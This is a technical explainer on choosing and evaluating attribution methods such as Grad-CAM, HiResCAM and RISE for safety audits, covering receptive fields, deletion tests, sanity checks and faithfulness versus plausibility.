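# Matching explanation methods to model architecture in safety audits: Grad-CAM, attention rollout and subgraph attribution

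## Four kinds of model and what an auditor asks of an explanation

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the weights in those layers, often millions or billions of them, and a person who reads them learns very little about why the network gave a particular answer. One response is to use an attribution method, which scores each part of an input for its share in the model's output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the result as a list of numbers that distributes credit or blame for one prediction among the input's features. For images, the scores usually appear as a heatmap, a layer of colours over the picture. Safety auditors use these methods to check whether a model that does well in testing does so for acceptable reasons.

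Many attribution methods use a model's internals, which differ by architecture. Grad-CAM uses the grids of activations inside a convolutional network, attention rollout uses a transformer's attention matrices, and subgraph attribution works on the nodes and edges of a graph neural network's input. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) reject the assumption that a heatmap method is a neutral instrument, based on their measurements on maps of defects in semiconductor wafers. They report that engineers in industrial inspection commonly make this assumption, training the strongest classifier they can and attaching a heatmap method afterwards.

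### How information travels from input to output

A convolutional network keeps the layout of the image through most of its layers. Each layer slides small filters over its input grid. At each position, a filter multiplies the values under it by its weights and writes the sum into a new grid, its feature map. Each value in a feature map therefore depends on a limited region of the original image, its receptive field, which widens from layer to layer. Near the end, many such networks average each feature map to one number, and a final layer combines the averages into one score per class, the logit. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a class is the model's confidence in it.

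A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, each a piece of a word or a patch of an image, and holds a vector for every token. Each layer has several attention heads running in parallel. For each token, a head computes attention weights over the sequence that add up to one, then uses them to take a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. The layer adds the result to the token's existing vector (the residual connection) and then passes each token separately through a small feed-forward network. Information moves between positions only in the attention step. The vision transformer adds a class token, which starts without any image content, collects information from the patches layer by layer, and supplies the vector from which the model computes its class scores. In the version that Jia and colleagues trained, a wafer map of 64 by 64 pixels became 256 patches plus the class token. Swin,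 like some other image transformers, has no class token. It computes attention inside local windows, keeps a spatial grid that shrinks from stage to stage, and averages the last grid before classifying, much as a convolutional network does.

A graph neural network takes in nodes with features, such as the atoms of a molecule, and the edges between them. In each round of message passing, every node receives vectors from its neighbours, combines them and updates its own state. Each round extends a node's reach by one edge, so after three rounds its state depends on nodes up to three edges away. The model then makes a prediction about a single node from that node's state, or about the whole graph by pooling the states of all nodes. The prediction therefore depends on both the node features and the pattern of edges. In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) cites this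 combination as the reason there are so many graph-specific explanation methods.

A reinforcement-learning agent acts in an environment and learns from rewards. Its policy maps what the agent observes to an action, and the network inside the policy can be any of the kinds above. Unlike the other models, the agent affects its own later inputs, because each action changes the environment that supplies the next observation. So a cue that contributes little to one decision can have a large effect twenty steps later.

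### Faithfulness, plausibility and localisation

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model used. Plausibility is the degree to which it looks right to a person. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) set out this distinction for language models and warned that where an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. Work on images adds localisation, the degree to which a heatmap falls on the object or defect that annotators have outlined. Localisation is convenient because a program can compute it from those outlines.

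It is easy to build a model for which an explanation can have high plausibility and localisation but low faithfulness. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) describes a network trained on images in which every bird appeared against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network could tell sky from bamboo with 97 per cent accuracy in pictures that contained no animal. A heatmap that highlighted the bird would be plausible, because most viewers would accept it as an explanation for the label "bird". Its localisation would also be high, because the highlighted area would fall inside an annotator's outline of the bird. Its faithfulness would be low, because the sky alone was enough for the network to predict "bird".

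Heatmaps can highlight parts of an image that barely affect the model's output. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted dogs, backpacks and other objects into scenes and trained a network to name the scene. Removing the objects did not lower the network's accuracy, and it raised its confidence for 86.7 per cent of correctly classified images. They then added to each scene a dog-shaped patch tuned to leave the model's output almost unchanged. Most methods they tested still gave the patch much higher scores than the background it covered in over 80 per cent of the images. The exceptions included Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, which measures how much the output would shift if each pixel changed slightly.

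People make the opposite mistake too. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) describes a tumour classifier whose positive X-rays all happen to have a small cross at the bottom. The model learns to use the cross, so a faithful heatmap highlights it, and the user wrongly judges the heatmap to be bad. For the same reason, the paper does not accept an object's outline as the correct answer. If a species of bird appears only in front of trees, the model may be using the trees too.

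*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) shows that localisation may reveal little about background use. The study tested a range of convolutional networks and vision transformers by adding noise separately to the object and the background. The models differed widely in how much they depended on the object, but the average overlap between their Grad-CAM heatmaps and the object outlines was similar, so an auditor with only the overlap scores would have rated them about equal.

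### What an audit asks

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) states the basic question: "What in the input mattered?" An auditor who asks this wants to know which evidence the model used for a given output, and usually whether it used a cue that it should not have used. The cue may be forbidden, such as a person's ethnicity in a credit decision, or spurious, meaning that it correlates with the right answer in the training data for no reason that will hold elsewhere.

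In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019), a skin-lesion classifier called a melanoma a harmless mole with a confidence of 0.996, and the heatmap highlighted the dark corners of the photograph. The paper sensibly concludes that a heatmap on a clinically irrelevant region is a reason to disregard the prediction, but that a heatmap on the lesion does not show that the model learned anything medically useful. More recent work still uses heatmaps to find such irrelevant cues. In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), Grad-CAM highlighted the lake surface for waterbirds that were easy to classify and a coloured skin marker for many benign lesions. That analysis left out two sets of digit images because their spurious cue was a property of the whole image, such as its colour, so there was no specific region for a heatmap to highlight.

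Finding the cue is also not enough. In the experiment with birds and dogs, the attributions highlighted the background, but the people who saw them still did not convincingly reject the model.

An auditor may also need to know whether the model ignores something that it should use, such as the lesion, an edge in a transaction graph or an obstacle in front of a vehicle. This is harder because a low score on the lesion could mean that the model ignores it, that the attribution method missed it, or that the model gets the same information from somewhere else. Yang and Kim restricted their benchmark to false positives, meaning unimportant features with high scores, and noted that the set of important features need not be unique. If two cues carry the same information and either one is enough for the prediction, removing one at a time changes nothing, and a tester who stops there will conclude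 that the model uses neither.

### Deletion and insertion curves

For a real image, nobody knows the correct heatmap in advance, because it depends on what the model learned. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a car on a road. If a classifier labels the image "car" because of the road, a localisation score penalises a heatmap for correctly highlighting the road. The paper proposes a deletion test, which removes the pixels with the highest scores first, a few at a time, and records the model's confidence in its class after each step. If the heatmap has identified the pixels the model relies on, confidence falls sharply early on and the area under the confidence curve is small.

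An image is cut into four patches, and two heatmaps for the same model and image rank the patches differently.

| Share of image removed | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, heatmap A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Confidence, heatmap B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

The area is the sum of the averages of each pair of neighbouring values, multiplied by the step width of 0.25. For heatmap A, the averages are 0.65, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, which add up to 1.20 and give an area of 0.30. For heatmap B, they are 0.85, 0.75, 0.45 and 0.15, which add up to 2.20 and give an area of 0.55. Heatmap B ranked the most important patch third. The two areas can be compared directly because both curves start at 0.9. A model that starts with lower confidence tends to get a smaller area whatever the heatmap, so comparing areas across models requires more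 care.

The insertion test does the reverse, starting from an image without the evidence and adding the highest-scored pixels first. The curve should rise early, so a larger area under it is better.

Both tests need a fill value to replace the missing pixels. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues set pixels to a constant, because a good classifier can reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings. For insertion, they started from a blurred copy, because revealing pixels on a blank canvas creates sharp edges, and a classifier may mistake an oval region on grey for a balloon. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) still follows that standard, with zeros for deletion and blur for insertion. But its deletion formula keeps the top-ranked features at every step, so it removes the unimportant ones first. The order of removal therefore needs to be reported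 with any published deletion area.

The choice of fill value can change which explanation method gets the best deletion score. A linear model shows why. It multiplies each input value x by a weight w and adds up the products, so setting one value to zero changes the output by w times x, while adding random noise to it changes the output by w times the noise, whatever x was. With weights of 1 and 3 and input values of 5 and 1, the zero fill makes the first feature more important (5 against 3), and the noise fill makes the second more important. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for linear models in general, methods such as gradient times input and RISE get the best deletion scores under zeros, and the plain gradient does under uniform noise. A deletion score therefore depends on the fill as well as the heatmap. The ranking of methods also changes with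 the fill in deep networks, and Jia and colleagues found that their order of model families reversed when they replaced zeros with blur.

An image with a region blacked out is unlike anything in the training data, so a fall in the model's confidence may come from the lost evidence or from the unfamiliar image. Nobody has fully solved this problem. A gentler fill keeps the image natural but leaves evidence in place. Picard and colleagues measured both effects and found that every common fill trades one against the other. Retraining the model on the altered images would make them familiar, but Yang and Kim observed that the test would then evaluate a different model.

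Insertion relies more than deletion on unrealistic images. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) preferred deletion because it begins close to the real image, whereas insertion begins from an arbitrary blank one. Picard's group later found that insertion gives steadier rankings than deletion, but that 80 per cent of its score comes from images far from the training distribution. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), a study of detectors of synthetic pictures, kept the test picture realistic by replacing a region with the same region of a paired source image. This avoids the problem for some tasks, but most audits have no such pair.

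A meaningless heatmap can score well on some related measures. Average Drop multiplies the image by the heatmap and records how much confidence falls, so a heatmap that scores every pixel 1 leaves the image unchanged and gets a perfect result. Domeniconi and colleagues showed that a nearly uniform heatmap also scores well on a composite measure built on Average Drop, but not on ROAD, which removes pixels in both orders, most important first and least important first, and takes the difference in confidence. To test which measures are reliable, they drew simple shapes over busy backgrounds that carried no information about the class, so the right answer was known by construction, and found that Average Drop tracked it worst.

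### Randomising the weights

A check that takes less work tests whether a heatmap depends on the model at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the heatmaps. A heatmap that stays the same cannot depend on what the network learned in training. Heatmaps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed. Those from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back to the input, did not, and neither did those from its combination with Grad-CAM. The unchanged heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model and no training data.

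A companion test trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised them, then compared their heatmaps with those of properly trained networks. Some methods gave mixed results. After randomisation, heatmaps from integrated gradients (gradients summed along a path from a blank image to the real one) still showed the outline of the bird, so somebody who only looked at the pictures would have missed that their signed scores no longer correlated with the original ones.

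Later work has qualified these 2018 results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reported that the outcome depends on the data. Guided Backpropagation passed on purpose-built images with two objects, where the label depended on only one of them. The check is still in regular use, with that caveat. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), one method's heatmaps kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after researchers had randomised the last three layers of the network. Its use has spread beyond photographs. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) applies the check to a graph-based weather model with five random seeds, and also compares each map with the raw input to expose methods that merely reproduce it. Gradient times input, which had mixed results in 2018, did well there. Passing the check does not show that a heatmap is correct, since a heatmap can change with the weights and still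 misrepresent them.

### RISE, a reference that does not read the model

When an auditor uses a different attribution method for each architecture, a difference in deletion scores may come from the models or from the methods. A model-agnostic method helps separate these effects because it only changes inputs and records how the outputs change, so it can run unchanged on every architecture. RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) is a common choice.

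It works by covering the image at random, many times over. Petsiuk and colleagues drew a 7-by-7 grid for each mask and set every cell to keep or hide with equal probability. They then enlarged the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shifted it by a random amount. The coarse grid has a purpose. Masks that switch single pixels on and off would be far too numerous to sample, and tiny scattered changes can throw a classifier off for reasons that have nothing to do with evidence. The model then scores each masked image, and the importance of a pixel is the average confidence over the masks that kept it visible:

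S(pixel) = (1 / (N · E[M])) · Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(pixel)

Here I is the image, Mᵢ is the i-th of N masks, f is the model's confidence in the class, ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and E[M] is the average value of a mask.

In a two-patch example of the RISE formula, the model's confidence is 0.9 whenever patch A is visible and 0.1 whenever it is hidden, and patch B makes no difference. The four possible masks keep both patches, A alone, B alone, or neither. The two masks that keep A both give 0.9, so A scores 0.9. The two that keep B give 0.9 and 0.1, so B scores 0.5. Because a patch with no effect can score well above zero, only the ranking of RISE scores is meaningful.

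RISE needs far more computation than Grad-CAM. The original experiments used 4,000 masks per image for one network and 8,000 for another, while Grad-CAM needs a single backward pass. The sampling also leaves some noise in the heatmap. RISE is also less independent as a check than it may seem, because it hides regions by setting them to zero, as the standard deletion test does. It beat the architecture-specific methods on that test in the wafer study, but some of its strength there may come from the shared fill value.

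### Faithfulness as two conditions

"Reflects what the model actually used" is a loose definition, and for years researchers relied on it and tested it with whatever method was available. Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs replace it with two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the scores to predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes under a stated family of interventions. If a word's score implies that removing it will lower the logit by 2.0, and removal lowers it by 1.9, the attribution agrees within a tolerance of 0.2. The second, validity, requires that the model was trained to handle those interventions or explicitly regularised for them. A language model trained to fill in masked words meets this condition for masking, so its response to another mask is meaningful. An ordinary image classifier does not meet it for zeroed rectangles, because its training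 images contained none.

By this standard, deleting features from an ordinary classifier's input by setting them to zero tests agreement but fails validity, which is the fill-value dilemma again. Plain gradients avoid strange inputs, but they describe tiny changes, and an auditor usually cares about the removal of a whole feature. Whether an explanation passes also depends on the stated family of interventions. With the two redundant cues, a score of zero for each correctly predicts the effect of removing either one alone but is badly wrong when both are removed.

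The definition is demanding, and it suits the company that wrote it, which trains a language model, Steerling-8B, to meet such conditions. Most models that auditors examine were not built that way. For those, Jia and colleagues take a more modest view. They treat faithfulness as a joint property of the model, the attribution method and the way pixels are removed, and don't claim to identify the true cause of a decision. The field has not settled on either view. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because each available test is a proxy with its own assumptions and the results vary with the task and the model.

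## Grad-CAM and the receptive fields of convolutional networks

Grad-CAM scores the cells of a small grid deep inside a convolutional network, often 14 by 14 or 7 by 7, and then stretches the grid over the image. A cell can score highly even if the classifier did not use it. Stretching the grid can also mislead, because it colours the pixels under each cell, while the cell's value may come from pixels well outside that patch.

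### Which pixels a cell depends on

The width of a unit's receptive field, the region of the input that can influence it, depends on the kernel size k of each layer, which is the width of the filter in cells, and on the stride s, which is how many cells the filter moves between positions. A filter of width 3 on the first layer covers 3 pixels, and a second such layer on top of it reaches one pixel further on each side, which makes 5. After a layer with stride 2, neighbouring cells lie two pixels apart, so every later filter widens the field twice as fast. For a network with a single path from input to output, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width r of the field from all the layers below a unit:

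r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁

VGG-16, a network from 2014 that still appears in many heatmap experiments, has thirteen convolutional layers in five blocks, all with 3-by-3 filters and stride 1. Between blocks, a pooling layer keeps the largest value in every 2-by-2 group of cells and moves with stride 2. Starting from a single pixel, the field grows like this:

| Layers | Pixels between neighbouring cells | Width added | Receptive field |
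|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 (2 convolutions) | 1 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 5 |
| Pooling | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Block 2 (2 convolutions) | 2 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 14 |
| Pooling | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Block 3 (3 convolutions) | 4 | 3 × 8 = 24 | 40 |
| Pooling | 4 | 4 | 44 |
| Block 4 (3 convolutions) | 8 | 3 × 16 = 48 | 92 |
| Pooling | 8 | 8 | 100 |
| Block 5 (3 convolutions) | 16 | 3 × 32 = 96 | 196 |

Grad-CAM usually works on the last convolutional layer, which in VGG-16 has a receptive field 196 pixels wide. Araujo and colleagues list 212 because they include the final pooling layer, which adds 16 pixels.

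A 224-by-224-pixel image becomes a 14-by-14 grid at that layer. Enlarging the grid to the size of the image turns each cell into a block about 16 pixels wide, but the cell's value depends on a square up to 196 pixels wide, which has about 150 times the area. A bright block on a dog's ear may therefore reflect evidence from its paws or from the grass. In many later networks, the receptive field is wider than the image, such as 483 pixels for ResNet-50.

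These figures are upper limits, because the pixels in a receptive field do not all have the same influence. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured a pixel's influence by how much the unit's value changes when the pixel changes slightly. A pixel near the centre can affect the unit along many more paths through the layers than a pixel at the edge. With three layers of width-3 filters in one dimension, the seven pixels in the field have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths to the unit. As more layers are added, this profile approaches a Gaussian. The effective receptive field is the central region where the influence is not negligible.

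For n layers with filter width k, stride 1 and equal weights, the standard deviation of the curve is √(n(k² − 1)/12). With width-3 filters, 24 layers give a standard deviation of 4 pixels inside a theoretical field of 49, and 96 layers give 8 pixels inside a field of 193. Quadrupling the number of layers only doubles the effective width, so the effective field shrinks relative to the theoretical one as the network gets deeper.

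The proof covers simplified networks, but Luo and colleagues found the same gap in trained ones. In a network that labelled street scenes, units with a theoretical field of 505 pixels had an effective diameter of about 100 before training and almost 150 after. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, shrank the effective field, and larger strides enlarged it. The effective field also varies with the training and the image, so an auditor who needs it for a particular model has to measure it. This takes one backward pass, with a gradient of 1 at the chosen cell and 0 everywhere else.

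Those measurements come from older designs with small filters. *WBMM* (2026) describes a return to large filters, from 7 by 7 in ConvNeXt in 2022 to 101 by 101 in a network from 2024. *UniConvNet* (2025) combines filters of width 7, 9 and 11 to enlarge the effective receptive field while keeping its bell shape. As long as the field keeps that shape, the position of a heatmap cell is a fair guess at the centre of the evidence for it, but the size of the enlarged cell does not show how far that evidence extends.

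### From class activation maps to Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM generalises an older method that works on one family of networks. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) started from classifiers that average their last feature maps before computing the class scores. Let Aₖ(i,j) be the activation of map k at cell (i,j), wₖ the weight of map k for the class, and Z the number of cells. Apart from a constant, the class score is

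y = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i,j) = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ [ Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i,j) ]

The second form only changes the order of the sums. The term in brackets is the value for a single cell, and the grid of these values is the class activation map, or CAM. The map involves no approximation, since its cells add up to the class score after division by Z.

But most networks of the time did not end this way. To use CAM on AlexNet or VGG, Zhou and colleagues had to remove the final layers, add the averaging step and retrain the network, which usually lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) avoided the retraining by taking the weights from the gradient.

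To compute a Grad-CAM heatmap, the auditor runs the image through the network, picks a class and takes its score y before the softmax. A backward pass then gives the gradient of y for every activation in the chosen layer. Averaging the gradient over all cells of a feature map gives a single weight for that map:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i,j)

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero by a ReLU:

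L(i,j) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i,j) )

Finally, the software enlarges L to the size of the image by interpolating between cells and usually rescales its values to run from 0 to 1.

The ReLU keeps only the regions that raise the class score. Removing it increased the error in locating ImageNet objects from 59.65 to 74.98 per cent in the original experiments. This result supports using the ReLU for localisation, but in an audit the ReLU has the drawback of hiding evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues recover this evidence by reversing the sign of the gradient before averaging, which highlights the regions whose removal should make the model more confident.

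In a network that ends in averaging and one layer of weights, the gradient has the same value, wₖ/Z, at every cell of map k. Averaging the gradients therefore loses nothing, and Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer gives the same heatmap as CAM. ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet are built this way. VGG-16 instead passes its last feature maps through several fully connected layers, which have separate weights for each cell, so the gradient can differ from cell to cell.

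Many later variants keep the weighted sum and change the rest. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, reviewed 57 papers that propose or analyse such methods and found that most differ in how they compute the weights, which layer they use and how they evaluate the result.

### What averaging the gradient loses

Suppose a layer has two 2 by 2 feature maps. Map 1 is [[1,0],[2,0]] with gradients [[4,0],[0,0]], and map 2 is [[0,1],[0,1]] with gradients [[0,−2],[0,0]]. Grad-CAM weights each map by its average gradient, which is 1 for map 1 and −0.5 for map 2. Adding the weighted maps and applying the ReLU gives the scores [[1,0],[2,0]].

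| Cell | Map 1: activation, gradient | Map 2: activation, gradient | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 1, 4 | 0, 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Upper right | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower left | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Lower right | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grad-CAM gives its highest score, 2, to the lower-left cell, but the gradient there is zero in both maps. If the classifier is a single layer of weights, the gradients are those weights, and nothing in the lower half of the grid affects the class score. The lower-left cell scores highest because map 1 is strongly active there and affects the class score through other cells.

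HiResCAM, from *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020), omits the averaging. It multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the maps:

H(i,j) = Σₖ Aₖ(i,j) · ∂y/∂Aₖ(i,j)

In the example, this gives 4 for the upper-left cell, −2 for the upper-right cell and 0 for both lower cells. The four values add up to 2, which equals the class score without its constant term. Draelos and Carin prove that this holds for the last convolutional layer of any network that ends in one fully connected layer. They do not claim this for earlier layers or for networks that end in several fully connected layers, and they recommend using an architecture that the proof covers when an explanation has to be trustworthy.

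The HiResCAM paper also reports a numerical comparison on photographs. HiResCAM's distance from the "locations the model used" was 0 for every class, while Grad-CAM's was never 0. This adds little to the proof, because HiResCAM's own formula defines those locations. The other results are more informative. Workers on a crowdsourcing site compared 250 pairs of heatmaps and, for most classes, judged the Grad-CAM version to be bigger, rounder and more focused on the labelled object. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly better with the object outlines in both networks (31.8 against 29.1 per cent in one of them). An auditor who chose between the two methods by localisation or by plausibility to people would therefore have picked Grad-CAM, the less faithful one.

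The error can also produce a false alarm. On chest scans, Draelos and Carin show cases where Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for findings in the lungs, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs for the same model and scan. A reviewer who saw only the Grad-CAM picture might have rejected the model for using the wrong organ. Some applied work has since switched from Grad-CAM to other methods. *On Thin Ice* (2025), a study of animal detection in aerial images, chose HiResCAM and a related method called LayerCAM because the animals are often small and averaging over the whole map blurs them. The resulting maps are finer, but the guarantee doesn't cover them because the final part of the detector is more complicated than the proof allows.

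### Heatmaps over a region that the model cannot use

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested the extent of this problem in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. They built networks in which one part of the image cannot affect the output, so a faithful heatmap should be empty there.

One theorem concerns a small network with one convolutional layer, a pooling layer and one layer of weights. All weights are random, except those attached to the lower half of the grid, which are zero. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM score of any cell has a positive lower bound that grows with the brightness of the image patch under it. This includes cells in the lower half, so on average Grad-CAM highlights every place where the image contains something. This happens because the weight αₖ comes from the connected half but multiplies the entire feature map. With random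 weights, the sum over maps is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and the ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, which leaves a positive average.

The theorem is limited evidence about real models because it describes an average over untrained networks, and the ReLU makes a positive average easy to obtain. So the researchers also trained a version of VGG-16 on ImageNet and permanently disconnected the lower nine of the 14 rows of cells in its last feature maps from the classifier. The receptive fields of the other five rows extend far down the image, so only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24 per cent of the image, cannot affect the classification. The masked model still had the right class among its top five predictions for 87.0 per cent of images, compared with 90.4 per cent without the mask.

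The test uses two sets of 100 images that show one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the blind zone. STACK-MIX joins the top of one photograph to the bottom of another, and STACK-GEN uses generated pictures of one animal on top of the other. The table shows the heatmap's magnitude inside the blind zone as a percentage of its total magnitude, where magnitude is the square root of the sum of squared scores.

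| Method | What sets the weight of a feature map | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGradCAM | average gradient, weighted by activation | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| GradCAM++ | average of rescaled positive gradients | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| ScoreCAM | class score when the map serves as a mask on the image | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| AblationCAM | drop in class score when the map is set to zero | 21.0 | 20.8 |
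| Opti-CAM | a search for the mask with the highest class score | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | main pattern in the feature maps, without the class score | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | no single weight; each cell has its own gradient | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Because the measure uses squares, a flat heatmap would score about 49, even though the blind zone is 24 per cent of the image. Grad-CAM's score of 22.7 is well below that, though it varied a lot between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4. EigenCAM scored above a flat map, which is unsurprising for a method that takes no account of the classifier. But the correct value is zero, and every method that applies one weight to a whole feature map missed it, including those that use no gradients, so the error comes from using a single weight, however the method calculates it.

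HiResCAM scored zero because the gradient is exactly zero at the disconnected cells. But its heatmaps were blank over the bottom 136 rows of pixels, or 61 per cent of the image, and the model can use 82 of those rows. Pixels in those 82 rows influence the prediction through the wide receptive fields of the five connected rows of cells, but HiResCAM shows that influence higher up, at the positions of the cells themselves. It assigns the score correctly to cells but makes the same mistake as Grad-CAM when it maps cells to pixels. An auditor who took the blank area as proof that this model ignores a region would be wrong about more than a third of the image.

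### What the choice of layer changes

Grad-CAM works on any convolutional layer, but the heatmap can change a great deal depending on the layer. Selvaraju and colleagues used the last one because it still has a spatial layout and its features are the most specific to a class. In their tests, the heatmaps became worse at locating the object at progressively earlier layers. In a 200-layer ResNet, Grad-CAM located a cat and a dog when applied to the last group of layers but failed when applied to earlier groups with finer grids.

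Earlier layers are useful because they have higher resolution. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* contrasts the usual 7-by-7 or 14-by-14 grids with earlier ones of 56 by 56, which keep edges and textures that disappear when a small grid is enlarged, but give noisy maps that differ less between classes. Receptive fields partly explain this trade-off. At the end of the third block of VGG-16, a cell depends on pixels at most about 20 away from its centre, compared with about 98 at the last convolutional layer, so its position shows more precisely which part of the image affected it. But Grad-CAM then averages the gradient over 3,136 cells instead of 196 to give each map a single weight, which is a poor fit because the later layers may use the same edge in one place and ignore it in another. LayerCAM was designed for this case and, like HiResCAM, weights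 each cell separately.

A Grad-CAM heatmap can depend heavily on the layer used to compute it. *MalariAI* (2026) applied GradCAM++ to a classifier of malaria parasites in blood smears and measured the share of the heatmap that fell inside the outlined blood cell. At the last layer, the conventional choice, this share was no higher than expected by chance, given the size of the outline. The study then tried several earlier layers of the same trained model and found one where the heatmap clearly concentrated on the cell.

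Treating good localisation on the blood cell as validation of the heatmap assumes that the model uses the cell. If the model had used a stain beside the cell instead, a search for the layer with the best localisation would have favoured the layer whose heatmap best hid the stain. An auditor should therefore fix the layer before looking at the heatmaps, or show the results for every layer tried. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends reporting the chosen layer, along with randomisation checks and deletion and insertion tests.

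Other methods combine layers. Winsor-CAM (2026) merges the Grad-CAM maps of all convolutional layers after limiting extreme values. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) argues that many of those maps are redundant because the grid changes size at only a few points in a typical network. It instead chooses layers according to the expected size of the target. Choosing layers this way suits a search for tumours of known size better than a search for an unknown shortcut.

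### Location, features and interactions

Grad-CAM can show roughly where in an image the evidence for a class lies. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search, and it reached only 82 per cent accuracy on new images. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. Adding female doctors and male nurses to the training set raised accuracy to 90 per cent. The improvement supports the diagnosis that the classifier had relied on gender, although counting the men and women in the training set would have suggested the same fix.

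The same paper compared Grad-CAM with a more direct test, which covers one patch at a time and records how much the class score changes. The rank correlation between the two was 0.254, where 1 would mean they ranked the patches in the same order and 0 would mean the rankings were unrelated. This was higher than for CAM (0.208) or Guided Backpropagation (0.168), but still weak.

Grad-CAM can produce a clear heatmap for a class even when the model gives that class almost no probability. In the Grad-CAM paper, researchers altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that the network classified it as an airliner with a confidence above 0.9999 and gave the dog's breed a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. Grad-CAM still located both animals. The paper presents this as robustness, but it is also a problem for audits. Rescaling each heatmap to the range from 0 to 1 erases the difference between strong and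 negligible evidence, so a clear map of the dog does not show whether the dog affected the decision. The auditor therefore has to report the class score with the heatmap.

Grad-CAM maps lose fine detail because they are computed on a coarse grid. When Selvaraju and colleagues used the maps to train a model to outline objects, the model missed bicycles, probably because their frames are too thin for a 14 by 14 grid to capture.

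Grad-CAM also cannot show how regions combine to affect a model's score. Suppose that one model's score is the sum of two activations, a + b, and another's is their product, a × b, and that both activations are 1. The gradient with respect to each activation is 1 in both models, so their heatmaps are identical. Yet removing the first region lowers the sum from 2 to 1 and the product from 1 to 0. An auditor cannot tell from the heatmap whether the second model needs both regions or only one of the two, but could find out by removing the regions separately and together.

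The heatmap also does not show which feature the model found in a region. In the nurse example, a highlighted face could stand for hair length, make-up or the outline of the jaw. Concept-based methods try to identify the feature. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) examined a picture of an astronaut on the moon that a ResNet-50 had classified as a shovel. An ordinary heatmap showed where the evidence was. CRAFT found two main concepts, which the researchers called "dirt" and "ski pants". They proposed that the network had matched the astronaut's suit to the trousers of people clearing snow.

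CRAFT splits the network into a part that turns images into activations, which must be non-negative, and a part that turns activations into class scores. A factorisation then approximates the activations from many images as sums of a few recurring patterns, called concepts. It can also break a concept down into sub-concepts from earlier layers. To estimate how important each concept is, CRAFT varies the amounts of the concepts and measures how much of the variation in the class score each one accounts for. Any attribution method can then draw a heatmap of where a concept occurs (*Sparks of Explainability*, 2025). People name the concepts by looking at examples, so the names are interpretations and can be wrong even when the underlying pattern matters.

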